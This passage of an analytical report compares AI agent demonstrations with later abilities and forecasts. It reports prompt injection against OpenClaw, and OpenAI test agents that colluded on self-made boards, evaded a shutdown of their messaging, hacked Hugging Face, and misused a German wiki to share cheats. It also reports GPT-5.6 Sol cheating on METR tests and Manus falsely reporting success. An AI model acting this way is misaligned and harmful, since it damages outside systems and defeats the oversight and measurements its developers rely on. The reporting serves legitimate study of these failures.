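*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) examined more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 agents. Many patterns matched those of human forums: a few accounts did most of the posting, a few posts got most of the attention, and interest in a post faded in a similar way. Unlike on human sites, upvotes grew more slowly than the length of the discussion. The similarities don't show that agents formed a society, because a site that displays popular posts first would produce some of the same patterns even if its users never took in anything they read.

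### What became of Moltbook and OpenClaw

Security warnings held up better than any theory of agent society, because they depended on what the software could reach, not on who wrote the posts. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* applied Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" to OpenClaw, which could see its owner's private data, read text from strangers, and send messages out. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's post as one stream of text, so it may obey a command hidden in the post. One tester, Lucas Valbuena, reported that 91% of his attempts to plant such commands in OpenClaw worked.

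Within days, criminals uploaded 14 fake "skills" to OpenClaw's public collection. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, told Fortune (2026) that the agents' conversations were "mostly performative", but he thought the site deserved attention as a live demonstration of the dangers security researchers had warned about. He asked what would happen when agents ran company networks or handled payments.

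Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, went to work for OpenAI. Agents continued to post on Moltbook. An executive at a financial company had deployed an agent called TomWikiAssist to write missing Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia banned it, which prompted the agent to post a warning to other agents on Moltbook. Gizmodo, which describes the case, adds that people at least direct most of the site's content.

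### OpenAI's test agents, summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with the usual safeguards loosened. It ran tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

About 1,200 of the agents found one another on a message board that one agent had created. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the intrusion. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* summarises these findings by a team from METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* puts the exact number of agents on the board at 1,206 and notes that some called themselves a "swarm" or "collective".

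The agents divided up the work. The agent that had created the board was running out of computing budget, so it passed its results to a successor with more, which assigned jobs to others. Agents that had already seen forbidden answers, or were close to the end of their runs, took on experiments that might ruin their chance of success. One agent proposed contacting a real person, another vetoed the idea, and the first complied. A few considered telling OpenAI what was going on, but none did.

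Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, but according to Fortune (2026), they appeared to decide that they would reach their goal faster together. The test's designers suspected that a few tasks were impossible. Fortune also reports that the models came to the same view, which seems to have led them to cheat. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems went beyond what the test intended, but that they should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

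According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the agents' messages on the board but decided to let the test continue. The company shut down the messaging in early July, but the agents set up a replacement, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal datasets, and it found no sign of changes to its public models.

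The outside team had six days and examined only part of the episode. It used AI agents to read the large volume of logs, and these sometimes missed evidence or stated errors confidently. OpenAI also set the terms of the review, and the policy researcher Peter Wildeford argued that those terms ruled out a truly independent investigation, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The counts of agents and messages are probably sound. The motives of the agents under investigation are less certain, because the evidence is mostly their own messages, and a model's account of its reasons can be wrong, as LaMDA's was. Unlike with LaMDA, however, investigators could compare the messages with the agents' actions.

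### Whether the agents went "rogue"

News outlets ran headlines saying that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He said the system had done what OpenAI asked, but by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that a model had developed malicious goals. He pointed out that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

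A second case made Woodward's explanation less satisfying. On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that other OpenAI agents had turned DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, into a message board. Independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared answers and ways to cheat. When the wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made new ones. OpenAI confirmed the episode after the story appeared and described it as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed. Reuters later reported that agents had used at least ten more sites.

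These agents had been doing ordinary web research, not a hacking test, so a test that rewards hacking can't explain why they colluded. Mowshowitz (2026) made this point in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* and gave a timeline in which the agents first managed to write to the wiki on 24 May and stopped on 22 June, just after visits from OpenAI's network addresses. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the edits, doubted that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the earlier case. It is hard to know whether disclosure would have prevented the attack, which happened even though OpenAI had already found and closed the later board.

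Nothing in either case suggests that the agents pursued any goal other than succeeding at their tasks. Willison (2026) used "rogue" in his title, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, but called the wiki episode an "accidental cyberattack". Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, said it was important not to blame the AI, which was merely doing what its makers had created it to do. Hobbhahn's distinction fits this evidence best, because the agents did things their developer had not wanted while pursuing goals it had given them.

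### Was Moltbook evidence for what followed?

The two networks differ clearly on Alexander's test. The messages between OpenAI's agents had real causes, because they were about problems the agents were working on, and they had effects well beyond the board.

| | Moltbook | OpenAI's hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| How agents met | their owners connected them to a public site | one agent created a message board |
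| Common goal | none | succeeding at the same test |
| Influence on one another | barely detectable in most studies | some assigned jobs and others did them |
| Effect elsewhere | a few small payments | an intrusion at Hugging Face |

Moltbook's famous posts were poor evidence that agents would do this. People and Moltbook's own instructions had encouraged agents to talk about plots and secret languages, so such posts would have appeared whether or not agents could coordinate unprompted. Suppose, for illustration, that the posts had a 95% chance of appearing if agents had that ability and a 90% chance if they did not. Someone who had thought there was a 20% chance that agents had it should then have raised that estimate only to 21%. No other reasonable figures would make the posts decisive.

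The careful studies of Moltbook could have misled people into the opposite conclusion, that agents do not organise themselves. Agents on Moltbook had no shared task and little to gain from one another's posts, whereas in OpenAI's test, an answer found by one agent was directly useful to hundreds of others. The studies were sound accounts of Moltbook but provided little evidence about agents with a reason to cooperate.

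Clark, Karpathy and Mollick still came closer to predicting the events of the summer than people who dismissed the subject. They argued that capable agents with a shared place to write might coordinate in ways nobody had planned. That argument would have been just as sound without Moltbook, but Moltbook made more people think about it. Alexander was also right about the direction, but his estimate of a "few years" was too long. OpenAI's agents were using the German wiki less than four months after Moltbook opened.

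Hardly anyone seems to have linked the two events in print, though people drew nearly the same lesson from each. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, wrote during the Moltbook craze that people usually imagine one godlike AI turning against them, but a group of moderately capable ones might do so instead. In September, Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who had read some of the wiki messages, warned of "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI". Douthat's evidence was mostly performance, but the agents Chiodo described had actually colluded.

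After the wiki story broke, the pseudonymous commentator deepfates suggested giving agents an open message board where people could read and join in, and Mowshowitz thought this might be wise. Alexander had seen a similar benefit in Moltbook, since people who can read what agents write to each other can catch misbehaviour early. This depends on somebody actually reading the messages. Anyone online could have opened DseWiki, and its operator spent hours cleaning up after the agents, but the researchers who exposed them did not find the messages until late August.

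## What the cases have in common and where they differ

This report has covered seven episodes so far, counting AutoGPT and BabyAGI as one, which is too few for a useful comparison. Five shorter episodes bring the total to twelve. That is still a small number, but the new episodes add a case from before large language models, two research projects, and one demonstration whose failures were left in public view.

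### Five shorter episodes

In 2017 Facebook researchers trained chatbots to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reported that the most heavily trained version outscored the people it bargained with. The researchers used their own test, but they published the code and data. Kahn explains that they had only adjusted the experiment because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, but newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down for inventing a language.

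*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town of 25 characters run by ChatGPT. The paper claims only that the characters behaved believably, and it denies in a footnote that they had genuine agency. One character started with the idea of a Valentine's Day party, twelve others heard about it, and five came. In the researchers' own test, 100 paid evaluators found the characters' answers more believable than answers crowdworkers wrote in the characters' place.

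In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, which it said could do machine learning research from idea to finished paper without human intervention, "except for initial preparation". Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tried the system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* and found that five of twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Four of the seven papers it produced contained wrong or invented numbers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who built the system, report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that a later version wrote a paper that passed blind review for a conference workshop in 2025.

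Manus, an agent for general office work, became widely known through a video in March 2025, and its makers called it truly autonomous, as Rai, Zhu and Chan (2025) reported in *China’s Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead*. Trials had mixed results. Purnell (2025) was favourable in *China’s Manus AI Agent Shows Much Promise in Test*, but The Rio Times' *Manus A.I. Review* lists 14 kinds of failure in two weeks of work on two websites, including false reports of success. By April 2026 Manus was a commercial product that made presentations and websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of AI agent developer Manus* (2026).

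In February 2025 an Anthropic employee began a public livestream of Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a children's game from 1996. Anthropic claimed that Claude had made progress, not that it had beaten the game. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an early assessment, judged that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, as *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* describes.

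### The twelve episodes compared

The table follows these rules:

- The literal claim is the main one, at its original strength, without whatever newspapers or viewers added.
- "Partly" in the third column means that some of the claim was true, or that it was true only with help the claim left out.
- Help includes borrowed models and software as well as people. "Stated" marks help that the makers disclosed at the time.
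- A test that the makers ran is not an independent check, even if they paid outsiders to rate the results.
- The sixth column names the ability that viewers thought they saw. It counts as real if it was in routine use, or an independent test had confirmed it, by early December 2026.
- The lead time runs from the demonstration to the earliest good evidence of that ability.
- A question mark means that a reasonable person could choose a different entry.

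| Episode | Literal claim | Held when made? | Human help or borrowed parts | Independent check | Ability later real? | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's bots, June 2017 | Bots can learn to bargain in English | Yes | People's dialogues as training data (stated) | Makers' own test only | Agents colluding unprompted: yes? | 9 years? |
| LaMDA, June 2022 | It is sentient | Unsupported | Leading questions, edited transcript (partly stated) | A reporter's neutral question got a denial | Sentience: unknown. Fluent conversation on any subject: yes | Under 6 months, for conversation |
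| AutoGPT and BabyAGI, spring 2023 | It achieves whatever goal the user sets | No | GPT-4 (stated) | AutoGPT failed nearly every question beyond about five steps | Long tasks without help: partly, mostly in software | About 3 years? |
| ChaosGPT, April 2023 | An agent equipped to destroy humanity | No? | A user chose the goal (stated) | None, but the video showed the failure | Serious harm from one instruction: partly, on simulated networks | 3 years or more? |
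| Generative Agents, April 2023 | Believable imitation of people | Yes | Written life stories, an idea for a party (stated) | Makers' own test only | Agents coordinating without a script: yes? | About 3 years? |
| Devin, March 2024 | It does engineering tasks and freelance jobs | Partly | Cognition picked the job and cut the request | 3 of 20 tasks succeeded | Assigned programming tasks: yes | 1 to 2½ years? |
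| AI Scientist, 2024 | It does research from idea to paper | Partly | Working code, starting ideas (partly stated) | 5 of 12 experiments failed | Sound research without help: partly | Under 1 year, for one workshop paper? |
| Claude Plays Pokémon, February 2025 | Claude makes progress in the game | Yes | A scaffold that marks where it can walk (stated) | Viewers saw the failures live | Finishing the game: yes | 15 months |
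| Manus, March 2025 | A truly autonomous general agent | Partly? | Outside models and browsing software | Trials disagreed | General office work: partly? | About 1 year? |
| FastRender, January 2026 | Agents built a browser from scratch | Partly | Borrowed libraries, an engineer's revisions | The code did not build at first, then showed simple pages | A full browser by agents alone: not yet | – |
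| Moltbook, January 2026 | Only agents post | No | Owners' instructions, people posing as agents | The site could not tell agents from people | Agents organising themselves: yes | Under 4 months |
| C compiler, February 2026 | Agents wrote a compiler that builds Linux | Yes | An existing compiler for some stages (stated) | An expert found a competent textbook design | Large programs from exact specifications: yes | None |

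The table would show lead times getting shorter even if progress had been perfectly steady. Those for Facebook's bots, Generative Agents and Moltbook range from nine years to under four months, but all three end with the same event, the collusion between OpenAI's agents in 2026, so Moltbook's is the shortest only because it came last. Recent demonstrations also cannot have long lead times yet, since an ability that appeared to exist in January 2026 has either become real within eleven months or has no lead time.

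A "partly" can also hide very uneven progress. In 2023 AutoGPT failed to plan a birthday party. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra estimated an 80% chance or so that by the end of the year agents could organise a child's party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, replies, food and cake. When she scored her forecasts that August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she found no clear case of an agent doing it. By then, however, agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics.

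### Claims about minds and claims about products

Claims about what a system felt or intended held up less well than claims about something outsiders could run. LaMDA's sentience remains unsupported, and the best-known plots on Moltbook came from people or marketing, whereas Anthropic's compiler did compile Linux. Part of this difference comes from the rules for scoring the table. There is no agreed test for sentience, so LaMDA could not have earned a "yes" even if Lemoine had been right.

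Product claims weren't reliable either. Devin's freelance job and FastRender, Cursor's from-scratch browser, both fell short of what the companies had claimed. Public access mainly affected how soon outsiders could test the product itself, which took two days for FastRender and nine months for Devin.

Some claims about intentions can be checked too, if people know the system's goal. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their bots had "learnt to deceive". For example, a bot might ask for hats that are worth nothing to it, then give them up in return for balls, which do have value for it. The researchers had assigned each bot its values, so they could see that its interest in worthless items was a bluff. The dialogue does not show whether the bot had anything like a belief about its partner.

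Knowing how a system was trained also helps separate cases that look alike. Newspapers told much the same story about the Facebook bots and the Moltbook agents that asked for private channels, but only the Facebook bots had changed their language because it helped them reach a goal. They drifted away from English because training rewarded them for good deals and not for good grammar. One would say something like "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it wanted three items and its partner could have the rest. Lewis and colleagues found that this drift happened when they trained both bots at once, so they kept one fixed. The Moltbook agents were not being trained at all. According to Kahn, they were repeating what bots say in science fiction and what people say on Reddit.

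### One success and reliable success

Devin's videos are the clearest example of viewers mistaking one success for a dependable ability, but an average can mislead in the same way if it leaves out failures. When failed talks counted as zero, Facebook's most heavily trained negotiation bot averaged 4.6 points out of 10 against people, and a bot that only imitated people averaged 4.7. On the deals they closed, the trained bot averaged 8.0 and the imitator 6.2. The trained bot bargained so hard that it reached agreement only 57% of the time, against 77% for the imitator.

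The AI Scientist's workshop result also needs careful interpretation. Sakana AI announced that the paper had scored higher than 55% of those written by people, but Lu and colleagues had submitted three papers, and the other two were rejected. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three papers of ordinary quality would average about two acceptances, but would get one or none about 22% of the time. The result therefore neither shows that the system matches human authors nor rules it out. The researchers judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference.

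People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Lu and colleagues argue, correctly, that this only saved money, since the system would have written the same papers anyway, along with others. But anyone using it for research would still have to find the good paper among the bad ones. Devin's users had the same problem because they could not predict which tasks it would complete.

Claude Plays Pokémon reverses the pattern, because the stream showed failures along with successes and viewers were more likely to underrate Claude than to overrate it. The eventual win was a single run, and Claude had some luck. Early on, it threw away an item that teaches a move for escaping from caves, which previous Claude models had used when they got confused, losing their progress. In June, however, Anthropic's newer model Fable finished another Pokémon game in about 50 hours of play, according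 to Cotra, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

### How much people contributed

What Sakana called "initial preparation" took a good deal of work. A user had to supply a working experiment in a special format, a program to plot its results, and some starting ideas. Beel and colleagues spent 15 hours writing the code and about ten more on ideas, checking and corrections, or roughly three and a half hours for each of the seven papers. They still thought this remarkable, because they estimated an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours for a paper of that quality. The system also cost only about $6 per paper to run.

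The makers of Manus did not mention the technology they had borrowed. A user got the agent to output some of its own code and concluded that it was using Claude Sonnet with 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source program for operating websites. The company's chief scientist confirmed the basic design, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025). He also acknowledged using adapted versions of Alibaba's models, as KrASIA's *5 things to know about Manus, the AI agent everyone’s debating* (2025) reports. The borrowing matters more to forecasters than to customers who just want a presentation, since much of Manus's future improvement would depend on companies like Anthropic.

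Some researchers were open about the help their agents received. Park and colleagues described the paragraph of biography they had written for each character, and Carlini listed the stages where his compiler relied on an existing one. Carlini's employer sells the model he was testing, so commercial interest alone does not explain the omissions elsewhere. Format seems to matter more, since long technical accounts usually described the help, while launch posts and short videos usually omitted it. Sakana made bold claims in its announcement and reported many of the limitations in its paper.

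Human help can also become unnecessary quickly. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, teams of people worked with a robot. When Anthropic repeated the experiment less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did all the tasks those teams had completed, without human assistance and about 20 times faster than the fastest team, though it still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely. The company says it has seen the same sequence in cybersecurity, where models first helped people, then people helped models, and finally models did most of the work alone. These are a developer's tests of its own product, but they are a reason not to assume that models will always need the human help they needed at first.

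### Better models or better scaffolds

Developers kept using AutoGPT's loop after better models replaced the ones that had made it look foolish, and the newer cases mostly fit the same explanation, that the underlying model limited performance. Lu and colleagues ran the AI Scientist with a series of models from GPT-4 onwards. Papers from newer models scored higher, and a model's release date accounted for about half the variation in scores. The weak point in this evidence is that the scores came from an automated reviewer the researchers had built themselves. They found it about as accurate as human reviewers, but when Beel and colleagues tried the reviewer that came with the original system on ten papers, five of which people had accepted, it rejected nine.

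In the Pokémon stream, as in AutoGPT's long tasks, a small gain in skill made the difference between failing and finishing. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one building, mostly because it ignored a key card lying on the floor. Opus 4.6 reached the last cave far more quickly but stayed there for months because it did not recognise the floor switches it had to push boulders onto. Opus 4.7 recognised them. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* describes the win as the result of a series of small improvements rather than a leap in intelligence.

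Even here the scaffold changed along with the model. For Opus 4.7, the developer added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and let Claude press more buttons in one step. Earlier changes had simplified the scaffold by removing a second copy of Claude that criticised the first. Nobody seems to have run the older models with the newest scaffold, so it's impossible to say exactly how much each change contributed.

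Two of the shorter episodes are evidence against the pattern. In Generative Agents, the model stayed the same, and the differences in results came from the scaffold. Evaluators ranked the characters' answers first when the model had access to the characters' memories, plans and reflections, and last when it had access to none of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, a year before Claude finished Red, because an engineer unconnected with Google had given it a much more helpful scaffold. He also intervened lightly, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master*.

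After its win in May 2025, Gemini went on to finish the game with less and less help, and by about March 2026 it could do so with a scaffold comparable to Claude's. In this case, a good scaffold let Gemini finish the game roughly a year earlier than it otherwise could have, and better models then made most of that scaffold unnecessary. A viewer who dismissed the 2025 win as the work of the scaffold would have been largely right at the time, but that objection would have stopped applying within a year.

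### Where experts went wrong

When Moltbook appeared, Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI begins to improve beyond human control. But its agents barely influenced one another. Musk was describing as present something that was at best on its way, and Swyx had made a milder version of the same error in 2023 when he announced that autonomous agents were already here.

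The opposite error was to treat the faults of current systems as permanent. Gary Marcus doubted that models like LaMDA would matter much to the future of AI. That dismissal proved wrong, though he gave no date by which to judge it as a forecast. Claude's Pokémon stream could lead viewers to the same mistake. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month* said that AI couldn't beat a game nearly 30 years old. That was true of Claude when the article appeared but no longer true by May 2026.

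Enthusiasts have misjudged the future as well as the present, and sceptics have not always been wrong about it. In 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus were clearly too optimistic about when Claude would finish Pokémon, and one of them admitted that his regular updates were partly to blame. Their 2026 forecasts were much better, and from February they mostly expected a win in May or June. Sceptics have been right about some things for years, as the birthday party shows, and Matt Rickard's ten-year minimum for complete autonomy could still prove correct.

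A few people judged both the present and the future well. Ethan Mollick thought Moltbook was mostly role-play but still warned that agents coordinating for real could get out of hand, as OpenAI's agents soon did. David Hershey, who developed the Pokémon stream, told Engadget in April 2025 that Claude might need to get only a little better to beat the game (*Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*). At the time, Claude was still deleting its own notes and getting trapped in loops. Both men said only what could happen, which is easier to get right than a dated prediction.

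Beel and colleagues took more of a risk by forecasting that later versions of tools like the AI Scientist would reliably produce ideas, complex experiments and high-quality papers with minimal human oversight, though they wrote that such tools had little practical value at the time. The workshop paper suggests that they had the direction right. "Reliably" is still too strong, because in 2026 Lu and colleagues still listed faulty code and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures. Beel and colleagues based their low opinion of the tool on running it, and their forecast on how quickly the underlying models were improving.

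## How forecasts from measured trends have fared

Most commentators on these episodes were reacting to a demonstration, not extending a measured trend. METR published its first time horizons only in March 2025, but they can be used to test in hindsight how a trend forecast would have done. Starting from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, a doubling every seven months leads to about an hour and a half by November 2025. METR measured 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, so the forecast was too low by a factor of almost four. It was still a better guide than swyx's announcement that agents were already here, since it put a full day's programming about four years away and the wait was a little under three. The test somewhat favors the method because the seven-month rate itself comes from data up to 2025.

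### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Opus 4.5 on METR's original tasks. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

The result of such an extrapolation depends mostly on which part of the past the forecaster extends. The table starts from 5 hours in November 2025 and runs for 13 months:

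| Source of the growth rate | Doubling time | Horizon in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 18 hours |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 5.4 months | 26 hours |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 4.3 months | 41 hours |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 2.9 months | 110 hours |

Cotra started with the long-run rate, which she took to imply slightly less than 20 hours, and raised her estimate because growth might have sped up. She did not have the two fastest rates, which METR (2026) published two weeks later with its revised set of tasks.

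In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In under three months, the record had completed more than half the doublings that Cotra had expected by the end of the year. She did not take the estimate literally, but she noted in Planned Obsolescence that METR had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes, including four reliably. She also cited the browser and the C compiler. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of 2026, if it could still be measured.

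According to Faisal, METR's November update put the time horizon of recent models at about a working week. That is close to the 41 hours in the table and to the top of Cotra's January range. So far, simply applying the 4.3-month rate at the end of January would have given a better forecast than Cotra's January forecast or her revision. This comparison is rough because the year is not over, newer models may be further along, and METR mostly estimated the human times for its new tasks instead of measuring them.

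### Ten tasks in five fields

Cotra had also made forecasts about ten specific tasks. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of 2026, and five harder ones about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence she scored them as of 13 August:

| Field | Task at about 80% | Status | Task at about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player | Not done |
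| Logistics | A child's party for 20 | Unclear | A wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Close | A ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | A paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

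She judged mathematics well ahead of her predictions, game playing and game design a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. It was unclear whether agents had met the journal paper milestone, because they had settled open questions but perhaps could not explain their work well enough to publish it. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

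The estimate of 30 to 50% rests on her impression of how far ahead some fields were, especially mathematics, because the count of beaten tasks alone does not establish it. Her probabilities implied that AI would beat about five of the ten tasks by 31 December, which at a steady pace meant three by mid-August. By then she had two clear successes, one probable one and one that she considered beaten "in spirit".

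Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which sometimes disagreed. Fable rated it likely that an agent had organised a child's party without anyone documenting it, while Sol rated it unlikely, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. Fable also initially scored the four-minute video as done because several start-ups seemed to offer exactly that, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Cotra added that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI systems. However, people whose views she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too optimistic.

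### What 421 people expected of 2025

One forecaster's record could be luck. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey by the website AI Digest that drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. They were therefore unusually confident in rapid progress. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

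| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs and features) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
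| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified by 7 percentage points and public concern about technology roughly threefold. They underestimated scores on OSWorld by about 13 points and on Cybench by 20, and revenue by almost half.

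The two biggest underestimates both began with an outdated figure. Respondents saw a Cybench record of 35%, but the organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The revenue figure used OpenAI's sales from August 2024, and a December figure would have brought the total to about $6.4 billion. Outdated data explains only part of the revenue miss, because growth at the rate the median respondent expected would have turned $6.4 billion into about $22 billion, while actual revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year. Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake and predicted $17 billion.

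Some respondents forecast Cybench results inaccurately because they did not extrapolate at all. Epoch AI found that they based their forecasts on how hard the test seemed, or expected companies to keep quiet about models that were good at hacking.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly because errors in opposite directions happened to offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a score of about 24%, against a previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards, which was still closer to the result. Epoch AI's reviewer had also put too much weight on o3 and expected a final score clearly above 50%. Unlike a viral video, the announcement reported a score on a fixed test, although o3 later scored lower in Epoch AI's own tests.

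Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained it, which is good calibration, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. Epoch AI suggests that respondents had poorer data on real-world effects, and warns that high scores on tidy tests do not show that AI can automate research.

Forecasts from measurements can also go badly wrong. *Think Fast* studied how well models work without first writing out their reasoning, using data from 2019 to April 2026. Its median forecast was that the time horizon for such work could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then tested OpenAI's new model on the same tasks and found a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range started at 8 minutes, which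 was still above the forecast for 2028.

### Too few long tasks, and runs that cheated

A handful of tasks can have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's original set had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. METR revised the set, adding 73 tasks and removing 15, and re-estimated the same models. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35 to 57%, depending on the version, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

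Such changes also affect long-range forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His reasons included METR's revised tasks and results from new models.

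Cheating causes a different problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

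| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded, partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That was a reasonable use of the trend, but it means this measurement could not also be used to test it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents built on other models had also cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks.

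The time one person needs may also stop being a good measure of difficulty for long projects, because people can divide the work. Cotra's colleague Tom suggested measuring a large task by how long a team would need instead. A project that takes one programmer a year might take a team a month. If team time is the better measure, steady progress would make the one-person horizon rise sharply once tasks became divisible, and forecasts that extended the earlier trend would be too low.

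### Whether the fast rate will last

The main argument for a slowdown is that developers can't keep expanding reinforcement learning, the training that gave models practice at long tasks, as quickly as they have. At first it used a small share of their computing power, so they could expand it many times over at modest cost. Once it uses a large share, further growth requires more chips, and horizons should return to doubling roughly every seven months. In early 2026, some forecasters expected this slowdown that year or the next.

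Doubling every three and a half months multiplies a horizon by about 116 over two years, compared with about 11 for doubling every seven months. METR's data cannot be used to determine in advance which path the horizon will follow. METR fits an exponential curve because it described the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and because METR has seen no sign of growth slowing. But the early part of a curve that later levels off also looks exponential.

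The slowdown had not arrived by autumn. If growth had returned to the seven-month rate after Opus 4.5, the horizon would have been about 18 hours in December, not 40. METR also assessed progress inside Anthropic in October. Its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

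If that is right, the feedback could offset the limits on reinforcement learning, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations.

### Tidy tasks and open-ended ones

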